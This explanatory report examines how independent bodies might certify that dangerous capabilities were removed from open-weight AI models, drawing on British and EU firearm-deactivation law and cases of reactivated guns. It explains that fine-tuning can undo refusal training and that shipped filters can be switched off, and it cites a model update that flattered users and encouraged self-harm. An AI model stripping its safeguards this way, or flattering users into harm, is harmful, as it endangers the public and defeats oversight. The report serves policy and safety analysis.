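# Certifying the removal of dangerous capabilities before open model weights are released

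## What would it mean to certify that a capability has been removed?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. As these models grow more capable, some could help users make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. A developer can try to prevent this before release through capability removal, which means changing the model, or training it differently from the start, so that it lacks the dangerous ability. To certify the removal, a body independent of the developer would test the model against a written standard and vouch for the result. No government appears to run such a scheme for AI models as of December 2026, but several have long run one for deactivated firearms, which are real guns altered so that they can never fire again.

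### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the developer's computers process trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Most of a model's knowledge enters the weights during this first long stage, called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. It typically takes far less technical knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

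Many companies keep their weights on their own machines and sell access through a website or a programming interface. This lets them filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out badly. A company that publishes the weights loses these controls. A hosting site can take the file down, but NTIA points out that people who already have it can keep sharing it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

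In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use these two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show what irreversible release means in practice. They add that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Licence terms offer little more protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

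An "open-weight" release also need not disclose as much as an "open source" one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outside certifier who has only the weights cannot look up what the developer left out of the training data, and has to infer it from the model's behaviour or persuade the developer to open its records.

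### Refusal, absence and resistance

When a developer says that a model "cannot" help with something dangerous, they may be making any of three claims. Refusal means that the model declines when a user asks. Absence means that the model lacks the ability and would produce nothing useful even if it complied. Resistance, the most demanding claim, means that the ability is absent and nobody can easily restore it.

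Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer wants to publish a model that cannot translate Danish. The quickest method is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline every such request but leaves its knowledge of Danish in the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it on examples of requests met with helpful answers, even if none of them contain Danish, and it will translate well again because the fine-tuning only has to undo the refusals.

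Now suppose that the developer keeps every Danish text out of the pretraining data. The published model produces gibberish however a user words a request for Danish, so a tester who only asks questions would pass it. Yet the model reads Norwegian and Swedish fluently. A little fine-tuning on a Danish grammar and some novels might supply most of what it lacks, and a user with a single document to translate might get by with pasting a dictionary into the prompt. So absence, though real, may offer very little protection. To support a claim of resistance, the developer would need to show that capable people had tried and failed to restore the Danish with a stated amount of text, computing power and time.

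Refusal has some value in a closed model, since the company controls which version runs and can watch who is trying to get round it. With an open-weight model, the attacker can alter the published file and choose what to run, so resistance is the claim worth certifying. Resistance is awkward to certify because it comes in degrees and concerns what other people could do to the model later. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. If they are right, no certifier could honestly vouch that a capability is gone for good. A certifier could vouch that restoring the capability takes more than a stated amount of attacker effort, counted in time, money, computing power, data, skill and equipment. The standard would have to set that amount, the effort threshold.

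American policy briefly included an early form of this idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a class of risky "dual-use" models. The definition, which NTIA reproduces, covered any large general model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. It applied even if the developer had added safeguards meant to block those tasks, so a model that refused them could still be covered because of what it could do after modification. The order did not quantify "easily", and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

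The American company Thinking Machines recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company concedes that refusal cannot serve as a durable safeguard once users can customise the weights. It defended the release by arguing that, even with refusals stripped out, the models offered no dangerous help beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. That is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and sources. It may well be a sound reason to publish, but it is not evidence of removal, because a model can have a dangerous ability in full and still add little marginal risk if others like it are already in circulation.

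### Which capabilities, and whether they come apart from the rest

The 2023 definition gives a fair list of what worries governments. It covered models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It also covered models that evade human control, which raises separate problems. Developers of open models most often test for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and some of these look easier to remove than others.

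Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular empirical findings, such as which protocol worked, under what conditions, and with which reagents. Thinking Machines argues that models learn these findings from particular documents rather than working them out by general reasoning. If so, a developer could filter those documents out of the pretraining data with almost no loss of the model's ordinary usefulness. Dangerous chemistry also relies on recorded procedures and results, so the same seems likely to be true there.

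Hacking ability is harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. Security flaws are mistakes in code, and finding them takes the same reading and reasoning as debugging. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Defenders want the ability to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do. There is no obvious set of documents that a developer could leave out of the training data to make a model bad at hacking but still good at programming. Some specialised attack knowledge does appear in particular texts, which a developer could filter out, but a model that codes well might not need it.

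The evidence so far loosely fits this division. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which filtering the pretraining data substantially reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. They read the research as suggesting that filtering lasts best when it removes an entire domain of science or engineering, and that it does much less for narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question how well filtering works for abilities, such as hacking, that are closely entwined with useful ones. They also report that one attempt at filtering, applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They suspect that implementation details matter a good deal, and note that developers rarely disclose how much data they filtered, which makes comparison difficult.

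The biological case is not settled either. Thinking Machines itself raises the main objection, that a model with strong enough general reasoning may re-derive what the developer withheld. This risk grows as models improve, so a removal that works for this year's model may not work for a stronger one built the same way. Dangerous and ordinary science may also overlap too much for a developer to remove one and keep the other. Still, the contrast between knowledge and skill is solid enough that a certificate would have to name the capability it covers. A developer might earn one for biological weapons but have no realistic prospect of earning one for cyberattack.

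### The parts of a certification scheme

Certification schemes for physical goods, such as crash helmets and gas boilers, generally have the same five parts: a written standard, a test, an independent checker, a mark or certificate, and a legal or commercial consequence.

Certification requires a standard precise enough that two competent inspectors would reach the same verdict. For an open-weight model, the standard would name the capability and how much effort to restore it the model must withstand. Checking whether a particular model meets the standard would require a tamper test, in which testers try to restore the capability and record what it took. Someone with no stake in the release must run or check the test. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that no independent private market for this kind of assurance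 exists and concludes that government must do the job at first.

A stamp in steel easily ties a verdict to one object, but a model's certificate has to identify one exact set of weights, because anyone can fine-tune a certified model and republish it under nearly the same name. Something also has to depend on the certificate, such as permission to publish, a place on a hosting site or protection from liability. Otherwise, developers have little reason to pay for a demanding test.

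Deactivated firearms are a useful precedent because the bargain is similar. A collector or a film company wants the gun but does not need its dangerous function. Someone alters the gun, a certifier (in Britain, usually an official body known as a proof house) inspects and marks it, and the law then lets people buy and sell it under much lighter controls than a working weapon. The certifier never sees most of these guns again, and a buyer may have good tools and plenty of time. The alteration therefore has to make the gun hard to reactivate, not just stop it from firing on the day of inspection. Regulators have been judging how hard reactivation would be for decades, sometimes badly, and assessing a model's resistance requires the same kind of judgment.

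Unlike a reactivated gun, a model with a restored capability can be copied. A criminal who reactivates one gun has to repeat the work for the next, but someone who restores a capability to a model can upload the result for everyone else to download. The level of effort that would deter nearly every amateur gunsmith may therefore be too low for a model, where it has to deter the most able and determined attacker in the world, who needs to succeed only once.

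### Rules and models at the end of 2026

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues surveyed the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. The EU came closest, with its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release. The code does not call for certification that a named capability has been removed.

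The United States has moved quickly since then, though mostly by agreement. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published it. Open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. A separate accord between the administration and leading companies is also nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays. Under it the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as participants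 and gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could eventually serve as independent checkers in a certification scheme, but they do not yet have a public standard for removal to check against.

California, New York and Illinois have binding laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law centrally requires each large developer to publish a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risk, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Such a plan describes how a company behaves but does not certify anything about a particular set of weights.

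*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals before Congress, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A regulator with these powers could require a removal certificate before weights are published. But in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), SAFE's sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, and do not mention capability removal.

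Open models are months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored the leading open models on a common scale and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer.

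The gap looks wider on cyber capability alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If gaps of this size persist, a dangerous ability that evaluators find in a closed model could appear in a downloadable one within about seven months, unless the open model's developer has removed it. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, according to Hedlin, so a scheme that bound only American developers would leave many of the strongest downloadable models uncertified.

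## How does a certified standard for deactivating firearms work?

Britain's Firearms Act 1968 defines a firearm as a lethal barrelled weapon that can discharge a shot, bullet or other missile, and most people who own one need a police licence. A gun that can no longer fire falls outside the definition, so a collector can keep it without a licence. But some of the faults that stop a gun from firing are easy to fix. Dealers, buyers and police officers need to know whether a gun counts as a firearm long before a court could hear experts and decide the individual case.

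### The mark and the certificate

Under section 8 of the *Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988*, a court must presume, "unless the contrary is shown", that a gun can no longer fire and is no longer a firearm if it meets two conditions. The gun must bear a mark approved by the responsible minister, and the body that made the mark must have certified in writing that work on the gun was done in an approved manner.

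Two bodies, the proof houses of London and Birmingham, certify that deactivated guns will never fire again. Their main job, which is much older, is to check that guns are safe to sell by firing them with a heavier charge than the maker intended. They do this under Acts of 1868 and 1978, according to *Firearms Law* (2015), a review by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales. Parliament gave them the task of certifying deactivation because they already certified that guns were safe to fire.

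The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, first specified what counts as approved deactivation work in 1989. It revised the standard in 1995 and 2010, and both later versions are more rigorous than the first. The 2010 version, *Specifications for the Adaptation of Shotgun Magazines and the Deactivation of Firearms*, is 47 pages long. It begins with the general principle that the essential components must be "unsuitable for future use". It then gives 26 general clauses and separate sheets for 28 kinds of weapon, from revolvers to artillery pieces, with stricter rules for certain prohibited weapons.

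Many of the standard's requirements are measurable. The Home Office set minimum widths for cuts, minimum angles for surfaces that the gunsmith machines away, and a minimum hardness for the steel pins. It also specified the thickness of gauge that an inspector should use on certain slots. The standard defines a part as "securely" welded only if substantial force will not move it until the key areas of the weld are broken. A gunsmith has to disable several parts of the same gun, so undoing one alteration leaves the others in place.

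The Home Office also wanted to preserve the guns' appearance, because that is what buyers pay for. Wherever possible, it chose operations that leave the outside unaltered. Melting a gun down would be safer but would destroy what buyers want. A developer who wants to remove one dangerous ability from a model and keep the rest useful has a similar constraint.

Normally, a gunsmith does the work and submits the gun to a proof house. The proof masters compare it with the specification and can reject any gun that they think does not conform, or that arrives in a state that prevents proper inspection. If the gun passes, they stamp it with the house's mark and the year, and issue the certificate. The British Proof Authority can also write an individual specification for a gun that the normal one does not fit, provided the result is stringent enough to meet the minister's requirements.

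Welding a gun shut helps make the alterations permanent, but it hides the work inside. The government's guidance page *Deactivated firearms* (2016) therefore requires a "double submission" whenever the certifying body cannot readily inspect a gun to confirm all the work. In effect, an inspector checks the gun before the gunsmith closes it and again afterwards. A certifier who wanted to confirm that a developer had filtered a model's training data might likewise have to visit before training ended.

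### The gap the Law Commission found

Suppose two people own identical rifles. The first has a gunsmith deactivate hers to the Home Office standard, and the Birmingham proof house marks and certifies it. The second disables his in a garage by a cruder method. Neither rifle can currently fire. Only the first owner benefits from the presumption, but the second may not need it, because the 1968 Act covers only weapons that can discharge a missile. Unless a prosecutor can bring his rifle within the law in some other way, he can keep it as freely as she keeps hers.

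The Law Commission described this flaw in 2015. Section 8 was "merely an evidential provision" that helped an owner prove a gun was no longer a firearm. It did not oblige anyone to follow Britain's approved deactivation standards, which were among the strictest in Europe. A separate 1982 Act covered guns that someone could restore without special skill or unusual tools, but it left much room for argument about which guns those were.

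The government had known about this for years. In a written answer in Hansard (2002), the official report of Parliament, the Home Office minister Bob Ainsworth described section 8 as "only an evidential provision". He accepted that a gun deactivated in another way might also no longer be a firearm, and said that the courts would decide in any prosecution.

The Law Commission found broad support for making certification compulsory, including from prosecutors, judges, the police ballistics service and the British Proof Authority. The Deactivated Weapon Association, a trade body, also supported it. Its members had already committed to selling only guns that a proof house had inspected, and it had lobbied for clarity about guns that had not been inspected. The Deactivated Gun Collectors' Association objected, asking what would happen to guns whose owners had deactivated them by other methods.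 It suggested a legal definition that included certain foreign standards and others comparable to the Home Office's.

The Law Commission considered two answers to the question. Its first proposal had four steps. A court would ask whether the object had once been a lethal barrelled weapon, and then whether it had a certificate. If it had none, the court would ask whether it could fire with lethal force. If it could not, the court would ask whether someone could readily convert it to do so. The legal status of an uncertified gun that did not fire would therefore have depended on how easy it was to restore.

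After consulting, the Law Commission thought that this would work but preferred something simpler:

1. Was the object once a lethal barrelled weapon that could discharge a projectile? If not, it is not a firearm, though it may be an imitation.
2. Does it have a certificate showing that it went through a deactivation process approved by the Home Office or the European Union? If so, it is a deactivated firearm and anyone may lawfully possess it.
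3. If it has no certificate, the law presumes that it is still a firearm, unless the person who has it can show that it is irreversibly incapable of discharging a projectile.

The third step reverses the burden of proof. The man with the garage rifle would have to prove that his gun could not be made to work again, not just that it failed to fire on the day. The Law Commission kept the option of proving this because it thought it wrong in principle to treat someone as possessing a firearm when the gun was permanently inoperable but lacked a mark, such as a pistol that had rusted solid on the seabed. The proof houses could still have certified such guns individually.

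The default matters for models too. If a removal certificate only helped the developers who had one, a developer who skipped the test could keep publishing models and describe them as safe however it liked. Under a rule like the Law Commission's third step, officials would assume that a sufficiently capable model still had the dangerous ability until its developer showed otherwise.

### What Parliament did instead

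The government chose a narrower remedy, a new offence of selling or giving away a weapon that did not meet the new EU deactivation standard. The Home Office announced it in July 2016 in its factsheet *Firearms* (2016). Parliament enacted it the following year as section 8A of the *Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988*, and it came fully into force on 2 May 2017.

Section 8A defines a "defectively deactivated weapon" as a former firearm that can no longer fire, but whose deactivation does not meet the technical specifications in force at the time of the sale or gift. An owner who sells such a weapon, gives it away or offers to do either commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Sales and gifts to people outside the United Kingdom are exempt if the weapon goes abroad, and licensed museums may transfer older weapons to one another. Because the specifications that apply are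 those at the time of transfer, many guns with valid certificates from earlier years need further work before their owners can sell them or give them away.

Someone who disables a gun crudely and keeps it at home does not commit an offence under section 8A. Section 8 still has its 1988 wording, and neither section contains the reversed presumption that the Law Commission recommended. The Law Commission records that the government took forward most of its recommendations on firearms, but on this point Parliament restricted the trade in badly deactivated guns and did not close the gap in the definition.

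Regulating transfers may have been sensible for guns, since a poorly deactivated gun does most harm when it passes from a collector to someone more likely to misuse it. The same approach would work less well for models, because a rule covering only later transfers would come too late once the weights were public.

### One European definition, many national methods

By 2015 the European firearms directive, which each member state had to put into its own law, already set strict conditions for exempting a deactivated gun from control. All the gun's essential parts had to be permanently inoperable, and it had to be impossible to remove, replace or modify them so as to reactivate the gun "in any way". Each state also had to have a competent authority verify the work.

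The states had no agreed method, so each decided for itself what a gunsmith had to do to deactivate a gun, and some required much less than others. Deactivated guns cross borders, so a buyer who wanted a lightly altered one could look for it in the most lenient country. According to the Law Commission, the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that these differences endangered public safety.

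The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2403* (2015) applied from 8 April 2016 and bound every member state directly. The Permanent International Commission for firearms testing, a body that oversees national proof houses, supplied the technical expertise. Only people or organisations with national authorisation may deactivate firearms. A separate verifying entity checks the work, or separate staff do if one organisation handles both tasks. The verifier marks every component altered during deactivation, without removing the original serial numbers, and issues a certificate that must accompany the gun whenever it goes on the market. Member states keep records of the certificates for at least 20 years.

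Each EU state must recognise the others' certificates. A state may add stricter measures, as Britain did, and may then ask for proof that guns arriving from elsewhere comply with them. After leaving the EU, Britain kept an edited copy of the regulation, in which a mark and certificate under section 8 replace the European ones. The British shortcut of 1988 therefore now depends largely on a European list of operations, though weapons outside the regulation's scope still follow the Home Office's 2010 specifications.

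In 2017 the EU also changed the legal status of these guns. Until then the directive had not covered properly deactivated guns, much as the British definition of a firearm excludes them. Directive 2017/853 brought them back within scope and gave them their own classification and definition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/337* (2018) summarises the definition, which again requires that all essential components be permanently inoperable and that no removal, replacement or modification could allow reactivation in any way. The wording of the required result hardly changed, but guns now remained subject to regulation after deactivation.

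### The five-week trial

In September 2016, five months after the first European list of specifications took effect, the European Commission set up a working group of national experts to revise it. The group was to remove ambiguities for the people using the specifications and make sure they suited every type of firearm.

The layout of the 2015 version helps to explain the complaint. It had three tables. One listed eight types of firearm, another described the operations for each component, such as the barrel or the frame, and the last was a grid of crosses showing which operations applied to which type. A gunsmith deactivating a pistol had to find the right column in the grid, note the numbers of the rows with crosses, and look them up in the component table. Some operations were alternatives to each other, and others applied only to some of the guns in their column.

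The working group asked for a trial before settling the new text. From 9 February to 20 March 2017, national deactivation practitioners tried out the revised specifications in what the European Commission called a "stress test". The main result was a decision to present the operations separately for each type of firearm, so that a practitioner could work down a single list.

The amended text does this, with 23 numbered operations for pistols and 13 for revolvers. Many of the requirements themselves also changed, though the European Commission does not attribute these changes to the trial. The 2015 text required work on the trigger mechanism only for automatic weapons. The new text also requires it for pistols, revolvers and single-shot rifles, and extends the rules to spare barrels. Some requirements became looser in form. The old text set a narrow hardness range for inserted steel and named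 a grade of welding steel, while the new one sets a lower minimum hardness and requires welding material that gives "a permanent and effective bond".

The reported finding of the "stress test" is about whether practitioners could follow the instructions, so the name is slightly misleading. The European Commission does not mention anyone trying to restore a gun deactivated under the new process, or say how many practitioners took part or how many guns they worked on. The trial therefore provides evidence about how clear the standard is, but hardly any about how well it prevents guns from being restored.

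Clarity is still worth testing, because if two competent gunsmiths read the same line differently, their certificates do not mean the same thing, and an inspector cannot fix that at the end. The short trial caught a basic fault in presentation before the new text became law. Anyone drafting a protocol for testing models could copy the trial cheaply by giving the draft and the same model to several laboratories and checking whether they carry out the same test. They would need a second trial, in which people try to defeat the safeguard, to learn whether passing the test shows that the safeguard works.

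### Listing the work or requiring the result

The British and European schemes specify both the condition the gun must end up in and the work the gunsmith must do. The legal definitions describe the condition, which is "incapable of discharging" a missile in the British Act and "irreversibly inoperable" in the European regulation. The technical specifications mostly list operations for the gunsmith to carry out.

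The great advantage of a list is that inspectors can check a gun against it. Two inspectors who measure a cut with the same gauge should agree on whether it is wide enough. The gunsmith knows beforehand what will pass and roughly what the work will cost. Nobody has to test the deactivation by trying to reverse it, which could damage a gun that a collector wants back intact.

However, a list can only cover designs that someone thought of in advance. The Home Office's *Specifications for the Adaptation of Shotgun Magazines and the Deactivation of Firearms* says that "difficulties have been encountered" with certain pistols and prescribes different work for them. It also says that the usual alteration may be impossible on a particular type of rifle, and accepts as much of it as the design allows. The British Proof Authority can write individual specifications for designs that the list doesn't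 cover.

A more serious weakness is that if the list has missed something, a gunsmith can complete every item and produce a gun that has a valid certificate but that someone can still restore. Because the list is public, anyone who wants to restore a certified gun knows in advance what the gunsmith did to it, and a method that works on one may work on every other gun of that type.

Requiring a result avoids these problems, at least on paper. The requirement applies to designs that nobody has invented yet, and to the pistol from the seabed. A gunsmith cannot meet it by following inadequate instructions. But an inspector can observe only that a gun does not fire today, not that its deactivation is irreversible. Inspectors have to predict whether somebody with a better workshop could make it fire next year, and they may reasonably disagree. Such a prediction is also of little use to an owner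 who needs to know whether keeping the gun is a crime.

Taken literally, "in any way" may also be a standard that no gun could meet, since a sufficiently skilled machinist can rebuild almost anything. In practice, the European Commission sets a lower standard. Its specifications are meant to prevent reactivation with "ordinary tools", which leaves open whether a professional workshop could do it. The years before 2016 suggest that a strict definition achieves little by itself, since every member state was bound by the same demanding words and their methods still varied widely in strength.

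The mixed approach seems better than either extreme, but it relies more on inspectors' judgment. The amended European text repeatedly lets a gunsmith weld a part, bond it or use other measures "with the equivalent degree of permanence". This sensibly allows for plastic frames, which can't be welded to steel, but an inspector can no longer rely on the list alone and has to judge whether a particular glue is as permanent as a weld.

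Under section 8, the proof house certifies that someone has done approved work on the gun, and the court then presumes that the gun cannot fire. The inspector does not have to establish that this kind of work stops a gun from firing. Every certificate therefore depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the specification, perhaps decades earlier, that it does.

For guns this is usually a reasonable assumption. Steel behaves predictably, and two rifles of the same model are nearly identical, so what an expert learns by examining one applies to the others. AI models offer much less assurance of this kind. If the success of data filtering depends on details of implementation, as Casper and colleagues suspect, a certificate that a developer had followed an approved filtering procedure would give the public little evidence about whether anyone could restore the capability.

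A standard for models would therefore have to put more weight on the result and require testing it on each model. This would be less manageable than the proof houses' work, because testing would cost more, developers would find it harder to predict whether they would pass, and the verdict would depend partly on the testers' skill. Requiring developers to complete a list of operations before testing might still be useful, because it would keep testers from spending weeks on a model whose developer had made no serious attempt at removal.

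### Evidence that the British list worked

In the same Hansard answer of October 2002, Ainsworth said there was "no substantial evidence" that people were successfully restoring guns deactivated to the 1995 standard. If nobody with a motive to defeat a published list of operations had succeeded in seven years, that would be an encouraging precedent.

The statement is still some evidence. Police recover guns from crimes, forensic examiners look at them, and deactivated guns carry a mark with a year, so the Home Office would probably have noticed a steady flow of restored post-1995 guns. The minister was also answering a direct question in Parliament, where a false answer has consequences.

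Ainsworth's answer is still weak evidence, because he gave no figures and did not describe any search. "No substantial evidence" leaves room for a few cases, and "successfully" leaves room for failed attempts. His department had also written the standard he was defending. He gave the answer in 2002, so it could not cover the tools that later became cheap and easy to buy. The Home Office's *Policing and Crime Bill* (2016), an assessment of proposed changes to firearms law, reported that law enforcement agencies had seen more criminal use of reactivated guns. This does not contradict Ainsworth, because guns deactivated to the 1989 standard, or to none, could account for the increase.

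Those older guns also make his statement harder to interpret. The tighter 1995 standard did not affect guns already in circulation. In 2015, the Deactivated Weapon Association told the Law Commission that roughly 85,000 guns from before the 1995 standard were still in private hands, a figure the Commission could not verify. A criminal who wanted to restore a gun in 2002 had good reason to choose one of these. The association argued that by 2015 rising prices had made even the older guns a poor choice for criminals, who could get a working weapon more cheaply and easily by other means, such as buying an antique. The lack of restored post-1995 guns is therefore to be expected whether the new standard was very strong or only somewhat stronger than the alternatives.

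A developer who reported no known case of anyone restoring a capability to its model would face the same objection, particularly if people could download a comparable model with the capability intact. Telling the two explanations apart for guns would require skilled gunsmiths to try to restore guns certified to each standard and record how much work it took. Ainsworth did not cite such a trial.

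## How did guns sold as harmless come back into use?

In the early 1970s West Germany sold surplus police pistols to civilians after deactivating them. By 1972 police were seizing some of these pistols in working order, and the sales eventually stopped. *From Legal to Lethal* (Florquin and King, 2018), a study for the Small Arms Survey, counts this among the earliest European cases but does not give the number of pistols restored.

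Britain has a rough count of incidents involving deactivated guns that had been restored. In March 1995 an MP asked how often criminals had used deactivated guns in each of the past five years. The Home Office minister David Maclean replied that he had no figures, but that the department had reviewed its 1989 standard because of concerns that people had restored some guns and used them in crime (Hansard, 1995). In July, when another MP asked about shootings, Maclean said the Home Office knew of 19 incidents involving restored guns since the beginning of 1993 (Hansard, 1995).

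The figure of nineteen incidents in two and a half years is best read as a minimum, because an incident was counted only if somebody recognised that the gun had once been deactivated. That usually means police had recovered the gun and an examiner had looked at it closely. The Home Office had promised the stricter standard in March, before it had any figure to give Parliament.

Around 2010, British examiners noticed the same unusual marks on bullets and cartridges from apparently unrelated shootings in Lancaster and Manchester. Detectives traced the marks to a single workshop in Liverpool that had restored at least 45 guns. Police linked four of the guns they recovered to nine shootings, including a murder. Florquin and King do not say which standard these guns had originally met, so the case does not show that the 1995 standard failed.

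Restoring a deactivated gun did not always take a workshop. In April 2013 a 19-year-old shot and killed three people in Istres, in the south of France, with a rifle he had bought deactivated from a German website for €267. He had no particular expertise, but he restored the gun on his third attempt using instructions from specialist online forums. In *The changing DNA of serious and organised crime* (2025), Europol, the EU's police agency, predicts that AI will make knowledge of weapon conversion more readily available.

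### The Slovak guns that still fired blanks

Film crews and battle re-enactors have little use for a deactivated gun, because it cannot fire even a blank. They can instead use an acoustic expansion weapon, a real gun that a gunsmith has altered to fire only blanks. The gunsmith obstructs the path of a bullet but leaves the firing mechanism working, since the gun has to load and fire blanks. Florquin and King conclude that this makes these weapons significantly easier to restore than properly deactivated ones.

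Acoustic expansion weapons began as working firearms, often military ones, and can withstand live ammunition. They are stronger than alarm pistols, which manufacturers design to fire blanks and usually make from weaker metal. Some acoustic expansion weapons can fire automatically once restored.

Nearly all the supposedly harmless guns that police have seized came from Slovakia, which had inherited large stocks of Czechoslovak arms and sold thousands of them to private companies. Slovakia had no national standard to ensure that the guns were altered irreversibly. Until July 2015 anyone aged 18 or over could buy one by showing an identity document, and some dealers sold them online. One shop, AFG Security, operated from the basement of an apartment building in Partizánske and advertised "original weapons, with insignificant changes", according to The Black Sea's *Route of weapons used in Paris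 terror attacks leads to Slovak online* (2016), part of an investigation by several European news organisations. A rifle cost between €230 and €500. French investigators believed that a moderately experienced gunsmith could restore one in two hours.

Estimates of the scale vary. German federal police told the journalists that AFG had sold 14,000 such weapons abroad. Florquin and King cite reports of up to 14,000 legal sales across Europe since 2013, without tying them to one shop. Europol estimated that smugglers took about 10,000 deactivated guns and acoustic expansion weapons out of Slovakia between 2009 and 2014. These figures count different things over different years, and most of the buyers may have been collectors, but some were not. A 20-year-old student in Bavaria restored AFG's guns in his basement and resold them on the dark web for about ten times what he had paid.

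In September 2013 the Slovak police sent an alert in English to police authorities across Europe, with 16 photographs, showing how easily someone could make these guns lethal again. The Black Sea's *EU's freedom of goods policy opened door to Paris terror attacks* (2016) explains why the alert changed so little in Brussels. EU law did not treat blank-firing guns as firearms because they did not fire bullets, and the planned EU rules on deactivation did not cover them because they could still fire blanks. In October 2013 a European Commission report noted the police experts' concerns, but the guns remained outside both sets of rules.

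The journalists' conclusion that the EU ignored the warning is fair when applied to legislation, but police forces did respond. In 2014 they set up a joint operation called Mars against the trade in these guns. Slovakia, whose police had raised the alarm, did not tighten its own law until July 2015.

### Paris, Munich and the confusion over whose guns were whose

In January 2015 Amedy Coulibaly carried out attacks in Montrouge, just outside Paris, and at the Hyper Cacher, a kosher supermarket in the city, where he killed four people. He had two vz. 58 automatic rifles and six Tokarev pistols. Florquin and King report that Slovak dealers had sold all eight as acoustic expansion weapons.

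The journalists used French case files to reconstruct most of the route. A Slovak gunsmith, Kol Arms, altered one rifle in 2013 and the other in 2014. AFG sold one to a shopkeeper near Lille who was also a police informant, and the other to a Belgian who was one of the shopkeeper's customers. The shopkeeper later told investigators that he had bought guns with the gendarmerie's knowledge to document a trafficking ring. The journalists could not establish how the guns passed from these men to Coulibaly.

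Accounts disagree about the guns used in the other Paris attacks. Two days before the supermarket siege, the brothers Chérif and Saïd Kouachi killed twelve people in an attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. In Time's *How Europe's Terrorists Get Their Guns*, officials and experts with information on the investigation say that some of the weapons were restored Slovak guns and others came from the Balkans. The Slovak Spectator reports a researcher as saying that Slovak arms featured in the attack. *Stemming the Tide* (Stojanovski and Srbinovski, 2026) repeats the claim only as an allegation.

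The Black Sea gives the more specific account. It identifies the Kouachi brothers' rifles as Zastava M70s, a Serbian model, and says they came from the Balkans as working weapons, not through the Slovak trade. The two attacks were close together and the attackers knew one another, so people may have confused the two cases. The evidence firmly supports a Slovak origin for Coulibaly's guns, but not for the Kouachis'.

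The same is true of the attacks in Paris that November, which killed 130 people. The Black Sea traces the rifles it examined to Balkan and other stocks of live weapons. In DW's *Guns linked to Paris attacks made in Serbia* (2015), the head of the Zastava factory confirms that it made seven guns whose serial numbers investigators had asked about. Quartz's *This is how terrorists get guns in Europe* cites a Wall Street Journal report that AFG also supplied the gun in a thwarted attack on a French train in August 2015, but the fuller investigations do not confirm this.

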